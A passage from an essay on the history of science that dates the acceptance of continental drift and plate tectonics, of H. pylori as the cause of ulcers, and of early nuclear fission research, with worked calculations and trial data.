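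The objection to the fit of the coastlines was weaker. Charles Schuchert, a palaeontologist at Yale, denied that the continents fitted as well as Wegener said, but in 1965 Edward Bullard and two colleagues at Cambridge fitted them together by computer and found the match very good. The usual explanation for the fossils, that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank, was the weakest argument. Isostasy had already made sinking continents implausible. In 1933 Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama instead. There was no evidence for these strips except the fossils they were meant to explain, but Oreskes says American geologists widely accepted them.

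By then drift had a mechanism. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive rocks stirs slow currents in the Earth's mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, and he published the idea in full in 1931. Hot material rises under the ocean ridges, spreads sideways and sinks again under the ocean deeps, carrying the continents along. Holmes also answered the objection that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they would through a solid. He argued that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady push lasting millions of years.

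Holmes's explanation of drift is close to what geologists believe now. According to Oreskes, many at the time thought he had found the cause, yet opposition in America hardly weakened. She concludes that the lack of a mechanism can't have been the real obstacle. That is probably too strong, because nobody could show in 1931 that Holmes's currents existed, and a sceptic could fairly say that he had supported one conjecture with another. In 1937 Alexander du Toit, a South African, published *Our Wandering Continents*, a much fuller account of the geological evidence, which also made little impression in North America. In Frankel's account, many courses and textbooks ignored drift or gave it a footnote.

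### Latitude from old rocks

The argument restarted in the 1950s because physicists learned to read the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and keep it. Near the equator the field runs parallel to the ground, and near the poles it points almost straight down. In between, the angle depends on latitude:

tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*

Here *I* is the angle at which the magnetism dips below the horizontal, and *λ* is the latitude at which the rock formed. Suppose a rock now at 52 degrees north has magnetism that dips at 49 degrees. The tangent of 49 degrees is about 1.15. Half of that, 0.575, is close to the tangent of 30 degrees, so the rock formed about 30 degrees from the equator, some 2,400 kilometres south of its present position. The compass direction of the magnetism also shows whether the land has rotated, but the magnetism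 does not record longitude. The method assumes that the Earth's magnetic field, averaged over thousands of years, always behaved like that of a bar magnet lined up with the Earth's axis.

Patrick Blackett's group in London found that England had rotated 30 degrees clockwise and moved north. India had moved about 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years, or nearly 9 centimetres a year, which is within the range geologists now give for plate speeds.

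Results from a single continent could also mean that the pole had moved and the continent had stayed put. Keith Runcorn, who led a second group at Cambridge and later at Newcastle, preferred this explanation at first. To test it, his group traced the north pole's apparent path through time, first from European rocks and then from North American ones. Because Earth has only one north pole at a time, the two paths should have coincided if the continents had stayed still. They were consistently apart, but pushing Europe and North America back together, as Wegener had, closed the gap. Runcorn changed his mind and supported drift.

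According to Frankel, the work that followed had provided the first physical confirmation of continental drift by the end of the 1950s. The latitudes inferred from magnetism also generally agreed with the evidence of ancient climates. The statistician R. A. Fisher joked that geologists must be "timidly peering out of their holes" at the news that geophysicists were talking about drift. Frankel writes that most geologists took little or no notice of the work. He says some did not understand it, some never read the main papers, and others rejected it on hearsay. He admits that he too underestimated it when he began to study the controversy.

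Dan McKenzie, one of the founders of plate tectonics, defended the doubters in 1977. He said that the magnetic argument required a long chain of reasoning from an untested assumption about the earth's ancient magnetic field, and that such chains are rarely right in the earth sciences. This is a serious defence of anyone who had read the papers and remained unsure, but a weaker one of people who relied on hearsay. The specialists also disagreed with each other, which gave outsiders a reason to wait.

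### Stripes on the sea floor

Meanwhile, surveys with echo sounders were revealing an unexpected chain of underwater mountains that ran through all the oceans for some 60,000 kilometres. Earthquakes were frequent along it, and the heat flow was unusually high. The sea-floor sediments were also surprisingly young, with none older than the middle of the Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot rock rises at the ridges, becomes new sea floor, moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the mantle at the ocean trenches. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. The continents move with the sea floor, so they don't have to plough through it.

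Hess called his 1962 paper "an essay in geopoetry", and he was right not to claim more. But his idea that new sea floor constantly forms at ridges led to a good test. The Earth's magnetic field reverses at irregular intervals, so a compass needle that now points north would at times have pointed south. If Hess was right, new sea floor should record each reversal as it cools, forming long stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to the ridge, with the stripes on one side mirroring those on the other.

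Fred Vine, a Cambridge graduate student, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews published this prediction in 1963. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea at about the same time, but *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his paper. Ruse quotes a verdict, evidently on that paper, that the idea was "more suitable for discussion at a cocktail party". This was an insulting way to treat a correct idea, but it probably did the science little harm, since Vine and Matthews published within months and few people believed them either.

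One reason was that the dates of the reversals of the Earth's magnetic field were still uncertain. Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple, working in California, collected lavas from islands and continents and measured the magnetism and radiometric age of each sample. In 1964 they published a timescale of the reversals over the last few million years. Researchers could then tow a magnetometer, which measures the strength of the magnetic field, behind a ship and compare the magnetic stripes on the seafloor with the timescale. The reading rises slightly over rock that formed when the field pointed the way it does now and falls over rock from a reversed period.

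The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the central stripe reaches 14 kilometres from the crest of the ridge on each side. In 1966 geologists put the last reversal at about 700,000 years ago (the modern figure is nearer 780,000). Fourteen kilometres is 1.4 million centimetres, so the floor has moved at

1,400,000 cm ÷ 700,000 years = 2 cm a year

on each side, and the ocean is widening by 4 centimetres a year. An ocean 5,000 kilometres wide would need 125 million years to open at that rate. The numbers are an illustration, but they are roughly right for the South Atlantic, and they put the split in the Cretaceous period, where Wegener had put it.

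Geologists can calculate the speed from one stripe, then test the theory by predicting where all the others should be. At 2 centimetres a year, a reversal 2.5 million years ago should leave an edge 50 kilometres from the crest on both sides. A theory of fixed continents gives no reason to expect this.

The first comparison, in 1965, was only a partial success. Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson used a ridge off Vancouver Island, and the stripes fitted the timescale only if the spreading had sped up and slowed down. The timescale was missing a short period of normal magnetism about 900,000 years ago. Doell and Dalrymple reported this period in 1966, and with it added, the stripes fitted a nearly steady rate.

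The clearest profile came from the research ship *Eltanin*, which had crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. Walter Pitman, at the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, found that one crossing, Eltanin 19, was almost perfectly symmetrical. A colleague recalled that James Heirtzler, also at Lamont, at first thought it "too perfect" and blamed electrical currents in the mantle. Later that year, he and Pitman published the profile with a model in which a sea floor spreading steadily over more than 10 million years reproduced the pattern.

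### Acceptance in 1966 and 1967

Lamont researchers showed the Eltanin profile in April 1966 at an American Geophysical Union meeting, where it "overwhelmed the audience", according to one history of the period. On 11 and 12 November a smaller group met privately at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. Hess, Vine, Bullard, McKenzie and much of the Lamont staff attended. Michael Rampino described the meeting fifty years later in Eos, the Union's magazine.

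The same sequence of magnetic reversals appeared in three kinds of record. Cox and his colleagues found it in dated lavas, and Pitman and Heirtzler found it running sideways across the sea floor. Neil Opdyke's group at Lamont found it running down through cores of mud from the ocean bottom, where grains of magnetite had settled in line with the Earth's magnetic field at the time. It is hard to see how all three could agree by chance.

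Lynn Sykes, a Lamont seismologist, provided evidence that did not depend on magnetism. In many places long fractures cut across the ridges and offset one section sideways from the next. Wilson had pointed out in 1965 that if new floor spreads from both sections, the rock on either side of the fracture between them must slide in the opposite direction to the one that would have produced the offset. Sykes worked out the direction from earthquake records, and it matched Wilson's prediction.

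Several people left the New York meeting convinced. *Eos* originally gave the meeting a bigger role, but after readers objected, it published a correction describing the meeting as one step in a long process. Many people had already changed their minds in April. But Ursula Marvin, a geologist who wrote one of the first histories of the subject, dates the change among American scientists to the winter of 1966 and says a reaction was well under way by the following spring.

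On 29 April 1967, *Science News* reported that geologists were split between those who found the evidence for drift "formidable" and those who thought it fell short of proof (reprinted in Saey, *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*). That year and the next, McKenzie and Robert Parker in California and Jason Morgan at Princeton showed that the Earth's surface behaves as a set of rigid plates, each rotating about a fixed point. This theory, plate tectonics, replaced Wegener's. Geologists who had objected for forty years that Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents accepted the new theory almost at once, although nobody knew what drove the plates.

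The stripes alone could not rule out Bruce Heezen and Samuel Carey's argument that the sea floor was spreading because the whole Earth was expanding. A better argument against expansion was that old sea floor sinks at the trenches, which Frankel says researchers confirmed in 1967. So researchers agreed on the rest of the theory slightly after they accepted that the sea floor spreads and the continents move.

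Some opponents never gave in. Dutch, in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, recalls a journal editor in the 1970s who let fellow opponents publish freely. Dutch was then a graduate student at Columbia, where researchers who had helped win the argument for plate tectonics read the articles with amused disbelief. Other sceptics accepted that plates had moved for the last 200 million years, but not earlier. More of the old opponents changed their minds. James Gilluly rejected drift in early editions of a standard textbook, but later wrote that plate tectonics was about as well demonstrated "as anything ever is in geology".

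Nitecki and others (1978) surveyed geologists about when they had accepted the theory. Respondents had to remember a change of mind from roughly a decade earlier, and few would have liked to remember being among the last. Geologists' writings from 1966 and 1967 are more reliable evidence of the date.

### Stubbornness or reasonable doubt

Oreskes describes forty years in which scientists resisted a theory that was largely right, most fiercely in the United States. She gives three reasons why Americans objected so strongly:

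- American geologists believed in testing several hypotheses side by side and distrusted anyone who began with one grand theory and then looked for support. Wegener seemed to them to be doing exactly that.
- They had adopted a version of isostasy in which all parts of the crust balance at the same depth. It had predicted gravity across the United States very accurately, and drift seemed to contradict it, because moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than in others.
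- They interpreted the past by analogy with the present. If continents had wandered, a fossil's surroundings might have been unlike anything alive today, and the method looked less safe.

Krill (2011) is harsher in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*. Krill, a geology professor in Norway, felt from the start that the rejection was a scandal, looked for cover-ups, and reports finding them, mainly in the work of leading textbook authors. His account needs to be read carefully because he found what he set out to find. Drift's supporters were also able to publish. Dutch points out that in 1910 a leading journal gave 43 pages to Frank Taylor, an American with his own version of the theory.

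Trefil disagrees. He thinks scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right" to reject drift, and that they gave up a lifetime's belief in less than five years once good data arrived. Oreskes's own earlier work partly supports him. In 1988 she argued that the evidence of the 1920s consisted of resemblances, which depend a good deal on the observer, while the evidence of the 1960s consisted of measurements.

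Where people worked also mattered. The sociologist John Stewart compared geologists' attitudes to drift up to the 1950s with their careers. Those who knew the rocks of the Southern Hemisphere tended to favour it, as did those who had trained outside geology. The more a scientist had published, the more hostile he was likely to be, which is relevant to Planck's principle, the claim that new ideas win because their opponents die. Dutch thinks that for most Americans drift answered questions "nobody was asking", since few of them studied the southern continents. This is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because fixed continents were also popular in Australia, which has some of the best evidence of southern ice. Frankel devotes a chapter to their popularity there, and he finds strong resistance to drift in the Soviet Union as well. American ideas about method can't account for the resistance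 in either country.

The length of the delay depends almost entirely on where one starts:

| Starting point | Date | Years to spring 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Wegener's first lectures (first claim) | 1912 | 55 |
| Wegener's book | 1915 | 52 |
| Holmes's full account of convection | 1931 | 36 |
| Magnetic evidence that continents had moved apart | about 1959 | 8 |
| Eltanin 19 profile shown in public | April 1966 | 1 |

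The end of 1966 is the safer date for the decisive evidence, which makes the delay in acceptance about a year. By then, a prediction made three years earlier had come true in detail, and separate teams had matched the magnetic reversals in lava, mud and sea floor. There is also a reasonable case for starting around 1959. Two groups had independently found large movements, and their results agreed with ancient climates that other scientists had worked out by other means. But the measurements depended on an assumption that few outsiders could check. Counting from 1959 makes the delay eight years, still far less than half a century.

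A fair reader in 1930 could decline to accept drift but had no good grounds for laughing at it, as Marvin remembered her colleagues doing. A stronger criticism is that so few geologists thought the idea worth pursuing, but it's unclear how much time they lost. The evidence that finally persuaded them required sensitive magnetometers, which the Second World War had improved for hunting submarines, and surveys of the deep ocean that nobody could have carried out in 1930. One of the scientists involved recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that they adopted the framework "that best explained what we thought to be the most significant observations". Before the war, the observations most geologists considered significant were made on land and close to home.

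The five dates are these:

1. First claim: 1912, when Wegener presented drift in lectures and short papers. Taylor had published his version in 1910.
2. Decisive evidence: 1966, with the Eltanin 19 profile in April and the matching records and earthquake evidence by November. The earliest defensible date is about 1959.
3. Specialists' acceptance: the late 1950s for Runcorn and some others who studied rock magnetism, and 1966 for most of those who studied the sea floor.
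4. Wider acceptance: 1967 for many American geologists. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.
5. Official action: none that clearly followed from the result, since governments had little to decide. The nearest is the Deep Sea Drilling Project, which the EGU, the European geoscientists' union, dates to 1968, though its planning had begun earlier.

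## The bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, 1982 to 1997

In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Western Australia, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers. They were right, and in 2005 they shared a Nobel Prize. Accepting their idea meant that doctors had to change their prescriptions, whereas continental drift had given governments little to decide. Researchers spent most of the next decade testing the idea, although in the popular story the medical profession refused to listen while patients suffered.

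### Acid and the sterile stomach

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below it. Up to 10% of Americans have one at some time, according to *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), a statement by an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened. In the early 20th century doctors blamed stress and diet, and prescribed bed rest and bland food. Later they blamed stomach acid, with good reason. Experiments showed that strong acid alone could produce an ulcer, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion helped patients. From the 1970s doctors could also prescribe cimetidine (Tagamet) and later ranitidine (Zantac), which reduce acid and relieve most ulcers, but they knew that the ulcers usually came back.

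Acid also kills most of the microbes that people swallow, so medical students learned that nothing grew in a healthy stomach. Pathologists had seen spiral bacteria there since the 19th century, but Marshall and Warren (1984) wrote in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* that the bacteria had been "repeatedly observed, reported, and then forgotten". One reason was poor specimens. Warren (1999) recalls in *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori* that before the 1970s most stomachs reached the pathologist from surgery or a post-mortem, when the lining had already decayed. The flexible endoscope, a tube that lets a doctor look into the stomach and snip off a sample, made fresh tissue common.

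Many accounts instead blame Eddy Palmer, an American gastroenterologist who examined 1,180 people in 1954 and reported no bacteria. His method was unsuitable for finding spiral bacteria. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier in the century, Edward Rosenow had blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and had recommended removing them. Others could not reproduce his results, and gastroenterologists were right to drop his theory.

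### Bacteria beside the ulcers

In June 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a blue line on the surface of a badly inflamed stomach biopsy. At higher magnification the line seemed to consist of bacteria, but his colleagues did not agree until he used a silver stain. He then found the same bacteria in almost half the biopsies from the lower part of the stomach, always alongside gastritis, an inflammation of the lining. Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him in 1981.

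The next year they took samples from 100 patients who had come for endoscopy. Separate departments recorded the endoscopy, tissue and culture results, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had them all. At first the laboratory couldn't grow the bacteria, because staff threw the culture plates away after two days. The first colonies appeared on a plate that had stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday.

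The bacteria turned up in 58 of the 100 patients. Of the 31 patients with an ulcer, 27 had the bacteria, including all 13 with a duodenal ulcer. But so did 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer.

Figures like these can't show whether the bacteria caused ulcers or simply thrived in stomachs that were already diseased. Acid-reducing drugs might also have allowed the bacteria to grow there. Marshall and Warren tested these possibilities as far as they could. They took tissue from well away from any ulcer, and found that the bacteria were associated with gastritis even in patients who had no ulcer. Their questionnaire showed no link between the bacteria and acid-reducing drugs. They also noticed that bismuth, the only ulcer treatment thought to reduce relapses, killed the bacterium. Even so, they wrote that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind" and called a bacterial cause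 of ulcers only probable.

### What Marshall's self-infection showed

Bacteriologists traditionally prove that a microbe causes a disease by meeting three conditions, known as Koch's postulates. They must find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in a pure culture, and produce the disease by giving that culture to a healthy animal. Marshall tried to meet the third condition with pigs and failed, so in 1984, after an endoscopy showed that his stomach was healthy, he swallowed a culture himself.

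After a week Marshall was vomiting and had foul breath, and a biopsy found gastritis and the spiral bacteria. The philosopher Paul Thagard interviewed Marshall and Warren for a two-part history of the case, and the parts differ slightly on how the short illness ended. Thagard writes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) that the gastritis cleared up by itself, but in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) that Marshall took an antibiotic on the fourteenth day and felt better within 24 hours.

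Either way, he never had an ulcer. The experiment showed that the bacterium could infect a healthy stomach and inflame it, which answered the objection that it only moved into damaged tissue. It was good evidence that the bacterium caused gastritis, especially after Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, also infected himself and had gastritis for years. But most infected people never develop an ulcer, and as late as 1995 nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting a person or an animal.

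Marshall's self-infection did not give him an ulcer or prove that antibiotics could cure ulcers, though popular accounts often claim that it did. The American Museum of Natural History's page *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"* credits him with the proof, and the headline of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, credits him with the ulcer. These errors affect how long acceptance appears to have taken, because if Marshall had proved his case in 1984, his colleagues would have ignored proof for ten years.

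### Clearing the infection

Infecting volunteers and waiting for ulcers would have been unethical. Researchers instead tested whether getting rid of the bacterium stopped ulcers from coming back, as it should if the bacterium causes them.

Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues began such a trial in April 1985 and published it in December 1988. They took 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection, and assigned them at random to cimetidine or bismuth, each combined with either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew the laboratory results. The paper, which Warren reprints, gives these figures:

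| Treatment | Infection cleared | Relapsed within a year, among patients whose ulcers had healed |
|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine and placebo | 0 of 22 | 12 of 13 |
| Cimetidine and tinidazole | 1 of 29 | 18 of 22 |
| Bismuth and placebo | 7 of 22 | 8 of 15 |
| Bismuth and tinidazole | 20 of 27 | 5 of 20 |

The antibiotic did almost nothing when patients took it with cimetidine, because the bacteria quickly became resistant. When patients took it with bismuth, it usually cleared the infection, and most of the ulcers did not return. Across all four groups, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not.

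That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients who got rid of the bacteria might have differed from the rest in other ways, for instance by taking their tablets more faithfully. Comparing patients by the drugs they were randomly assigned avoids this problem. Of the patients whose ulcers healed on cimetidine, with or without the antibiotic, 30 of 35 relapsed, compared with 5 of 20 on bismuth and tinidazole.

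But bismuth itself might have made the difference, by protecting the stomach lining rather than by killing bacteria. It also turns stools black, so patients could guess what they were taking. A comparison among patients who had all taken bismuth with the placebo partly addressed these objections, though the numbers were tiny. Of those whose ulcers had healed, 7 of the 8 who were still infected relapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 who were clear. Other groups reported similar results in 1987 and 1990. In Houston, David Graham's team followed 47 patients whose ulcers had healed on ranitidine alone. All 47 were still infected, and within two years 95% had another ulcer. But Graham's successful treatment also contained bismuth, and critics were still raising the objection in 1991.

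*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole* (February 1993) showed that antibiotics could prevent ulcers from returning without the help of bismuth. An Austrian team gave 104 patients with recurrent ulcers either ranitidine alone or ranitidine with two antibiotics. Thagard reports that ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only ranitidine and 2% of those who also took the antibiotics. The 2% is probably the rate among patients whose infection had gone. The NIH panel put the success rate of this drug combination at about 90%, and most of the remaining 10% would be expected to relapse, so the rate among everyone who took the antibiotics should be higher than 2%. Even so, the antibiotics had a very large effect.

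### The 1994 consensus

The NIH held its conference on 7–9 February 1994. Twenty-two researchers, some of them sceptics, spoke to a panel of fourteen people chosen because they had not taken a side. The panel recommended antibiotics for every infected patient with an ulcer, whether the ulcer was their first or a recurrence.

The panel was more cautious about the cause of ulcers. It found that the bacterium clearly caused gastritis, but that its link with ulcers was "more difficult to establish", partly because so few infected people get ulcers. It concluded that the bacterium had "an important contributory role" and considered the fall in relapses the strongest evidence. This caution was reasonable, because painkillers such as aspirin also cause ulcers, and acid still plays a part. In a later Dutch trial, treatment cured 83% of patients without an acid-reducing drug and 98% with one.

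In 1995 John Graham, a doctor not involved in the Houston team's work, argued in *The Lancet* that the bacterium might only be an opportunist, and that medical bodies should not recommend eradication until somebody had satisfied Koch's postulates for ulcers. Thagard replies that doctors have long accepted the microbial causes of typhoid and leprosy without meeting that standard. Removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the disease stops is also an experiment, and for ulcers it was the better one because it showed doctors how to treat patients.

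### Belief and prescriptions

Thagard reports that in 1996, two years after the consensus recommendation, many doctors were still treating ulcers with acid-reducing drugs alone, and some patients who had read about the cure in newspapers had to tell their doctors about it. He gives no count of prescriptions, so we can't tell from his account how far practice lagged behind the recommendation.

Some of that lag came from the difficulty of diagnosing and treating the infection, and a doctor who completely accepted the theory could still prescribe Zantac. The best-tested treatment in 1994 required patients to take three drugs for two weeks. Breath tests for the infection were not yet on the market, and the panel warned that resistance to one of the main antibiotics was as high as 40–50% in some poorer countries. *Modified Omeprazole-Based Triple Therapy* (1998) described the infection as difficult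 to cure in routine practice, because patients did not finish complicated courses and the bacteria resisted the drugs.

This case shows another problem with the claim that research takes 17 years to reach patients, besides the mismatched measurements that Slote Morris and colleagues found. The average combines the time spent testing a treatment with the time spent ignoring it, so it can't show how slow doctors are. The change in ulcer treatment was still incomplete 13 years after the first publication in 1983, which might seem to support the 17-year figure, but nearly ten of those years passed before the Austrian trial. A doctor who gave antibiotics to every ulcer patient in 1985 would have been guessing. The guess would have been correct, but doctors who were just as willing to act on a plausible idea kept prescribing lidocaine to heart patients for 25 years.

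### How much resistance there was

*Publish or perish*, an essay in a scholarly journal, sums up the reception of Marshall and Warren as "Nobody believed them." This is partly true. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. *The Lancet* delayed Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper for months because the editor could not find reviewers who believed it. Martin Blaser, an American infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman."

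But Blaser then looked for the bacteria, found them, and became one of the leading researchers on them. Other microbiologists who had heard Marshall at the same meeting in Brussels also found the bacteria. One was Martin Skirrow, a British authority on similar bacteria, whose laboratory repeated the Perth work on a small scale and sent the results to *The Lancet*. The journal published the paper two weeks later. David Forman, a researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, thought the theory "totally crazy" and set out to disprove it, but was persuaded. According to *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018), about 10% of new research articles on peptic ulcers cited the 1984 paper by 1986, so the discovery was not neglected.

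Gastroenterologists were slower to accept the idea than microbiologists because they already had an explanation for ulcers and drugs that worked. Thagard admires Marshall but calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager". He reports that even specialists who found the idea interesting were annoyed to hear Marshall press it at conferences before anyone had done careful experiments. Gastroenterologists changed their minds roughly as fast as researchers could complete those experiments. The Perth team needed more than two years to recruit and treat its patients, and then had to wait a year after treatment to see whose ulcers returned.

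Acceptance might have come faster with more money for research. The antibiotics were mostly old and cheap, so no company stood to earn much by proving that they worked. Many early researchers paid for their experiments with money meant for other projects, and public funding agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the work. Thagard found that the manufacturers of ulcer drugs did not resist the theory, although a two-week cure threatened the market for Tagamet and Zantac, which were among the most profitable drugs ever sold because ulcers kept coming back. Pfizer, which made the tinidazole, even helped to pay for the Perth trial.

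Money probably did more to delay the change in practice. Many doctors learn about treatments from newsletters and drug company announcements rather than by reading clinical trials, and no company had much reason to announce a cure that used generic drugs. By 1996 Americans could also buy Tagamet and Zantac without a prescription, so they could treat their symptoms without seeing a doctor who might test for the infection.

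Dated by the same five events as the earlier cases, the acceptance of the bacterial theory took about a year from the decisive evidence, or a little over five on the least generous count:

1. First claim: late 1982, when Marshall presented the study of 100 patients at a local medical meeting. The first publication was a pair of letters in *The Lancet* on 4 June 1983.
2. Decisive evidence: February 1993, when the Austrian trial ruled out bismuth as the explanation. The earliest defensible date is December 1988, when the Perth trial appeared.
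3. Specialists' acceptance: February 1994 for gastroenterologists, when most speakers at the NIH conference supported the theory. Microbiologists had accepted within a year or two of the first letters that the bacterium lived in the stomach.
4. Wider acceptance: after 1994, according to *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009), a study of citations. Many doctors had still not changed their prescriptions in 1996.
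5. Official action: 9 February 1994, when the NIH panel recommended antibiotics, although its statement was advice to doctors and not government policy.

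## Two warnings to governments, on nuclear fission and the ozone hole

Some scientific results are also warning signs, meaning evidence of a present or approaching danger other than the harm itself. For these results, the most important date is when a government acts. The discovery in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split pointed towards a new kind of bomb. Physicists accepted fission within weeks, but the US government took nearly three years to treat it as urgent. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments began to restrict the gases about four years later. In 1987 they agreed to halve production, before scientists had settled whether the gases had caused a hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

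### Fission

In 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. They expected to make elements close to uranium in weight but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released an enormous amount of energy. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history of the American bomb, notes that the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without recognising it.

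Other physicists could check the result in an afternoon. When a nucleus splits, the two fragments fly apart so fast that they produce an unmistakable electrical pulse in an ionization chamber, a detector that many laboratories already owned. According to Physics Today (1985), Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on 22 December 1938, and it reached Copenhagen on 7 January. Frisch discussed it there with George Placzek, who was known for doubting everything and whose scepticism prodded him into doing an experiment. Frisch saw the pulses on 13 January.

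The Danish physicist Niels Bohr carried the news to America by ship. A team at Columbia University in New York detected the fragments on 25 January, and teams at Johns Hopkins and the Carnegie Institution did so on 28 January. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper while having his hair cut, rushed out of the chair, and confirmed it on 31 January. *Bohr's Trip to America* adds that Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a French confirmation on 30 January. Six laboratories had seen fission within 24 days of the paper's arrival in Copenhagen. Frisch took almost a week to tell Bohr about his own experiment because it seemed to him "just additional evidence of a discovery already made".

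### Fermi's ten per cent

Scientists could split uranium but could not yet use the energy, because a laboratory source of neutrons splits only a few atoms at a time. To release energy on a large scale, each splitting atom would have to set off others, in a chain reaction.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed hopes of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he read the remark in a London newspaper. Soon afterwards, as he crossed a street, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep such a reaction going. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't find such an element. He wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent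 on 21 December 1938, the day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper.

When Szilard heard about fission in January, he guessed that the fragments would emit neutrons. He wanted physicists to keep quiet about it because he feared Germany might build a bomb. Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia, had also thought that neutrons might be emitted. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to speak to Fermi about secrecy, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. According to Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and said that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per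 cent chance of dying.

Fermi was making a forecast before anyone had measured whether fission released neutrons, but people often tell this story as an example of a great physicist failing to foresee his own invention, because he built the first reactor less than four years later. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that a ten per cent estimate may have been perfectly good, since things with a one-in-ten chance do sometimes happen. It also suggests that writers may have hand-picked the case. A reader who replied to that essay made the better criticism that "remote" misleads listeners even if the number behind it is reasonable. An official who heard only Fermi's phrase would have gone back to other work. The evidence for the exchange is also rather thin, since Szilard recorded it about 20 years later and in a way that favours himself.

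Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have disagreed about what to do even if they had given the same odds.

### Neutrons per fission

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used it to look for fast neutrons from uranium. They exposed 2,300 grams of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and counted the fast ones that came out (Szilard and Zinn, 1939, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*). Their detector registered about 50 pulses a minute. When they shielded the uranium with cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, the count fell to 5, so the other 45 had to come from the uranium.

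To work out how many neutrons each fission released, they also needed the number of fissions. A second detector, lined with uranium oxide, recorded about 45 fissions a minute from a surface layer weighing 0.13 grams. The full sample was nearly 18,000 times heavier, so about 800,000 of its atoms were splitting every minute. After correcting for the many neutrons their detector missed, they calculated about two neutrons per fission. They called this a rough estimate, but Fermi's group at Columbia and Joliot-Curie's in Paris independently found neutrons the same month.

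Two neutrons per fission may sound like plenty, but most of them can go to waste. Some escape from the uranium altogether, and impurities or other uranium atoms absorb others without splitting. Physicists therefore use a reproduction factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another:

*k* = neutrons released per fission × share that cause another fission

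Suppose each fission releases two neutrons and 60% of them are lost. Then *k* is 0.8, and 1,000 fissions lead to 800, then 640, and only about 12 after 20 rounds. If 45% are lost, *k* is 1.1, and 1,000 fissions grow to about 6,700 after 20 rounds. A modest difference in the losses determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing, and in 1939 nobody could calculate the losses accurately.

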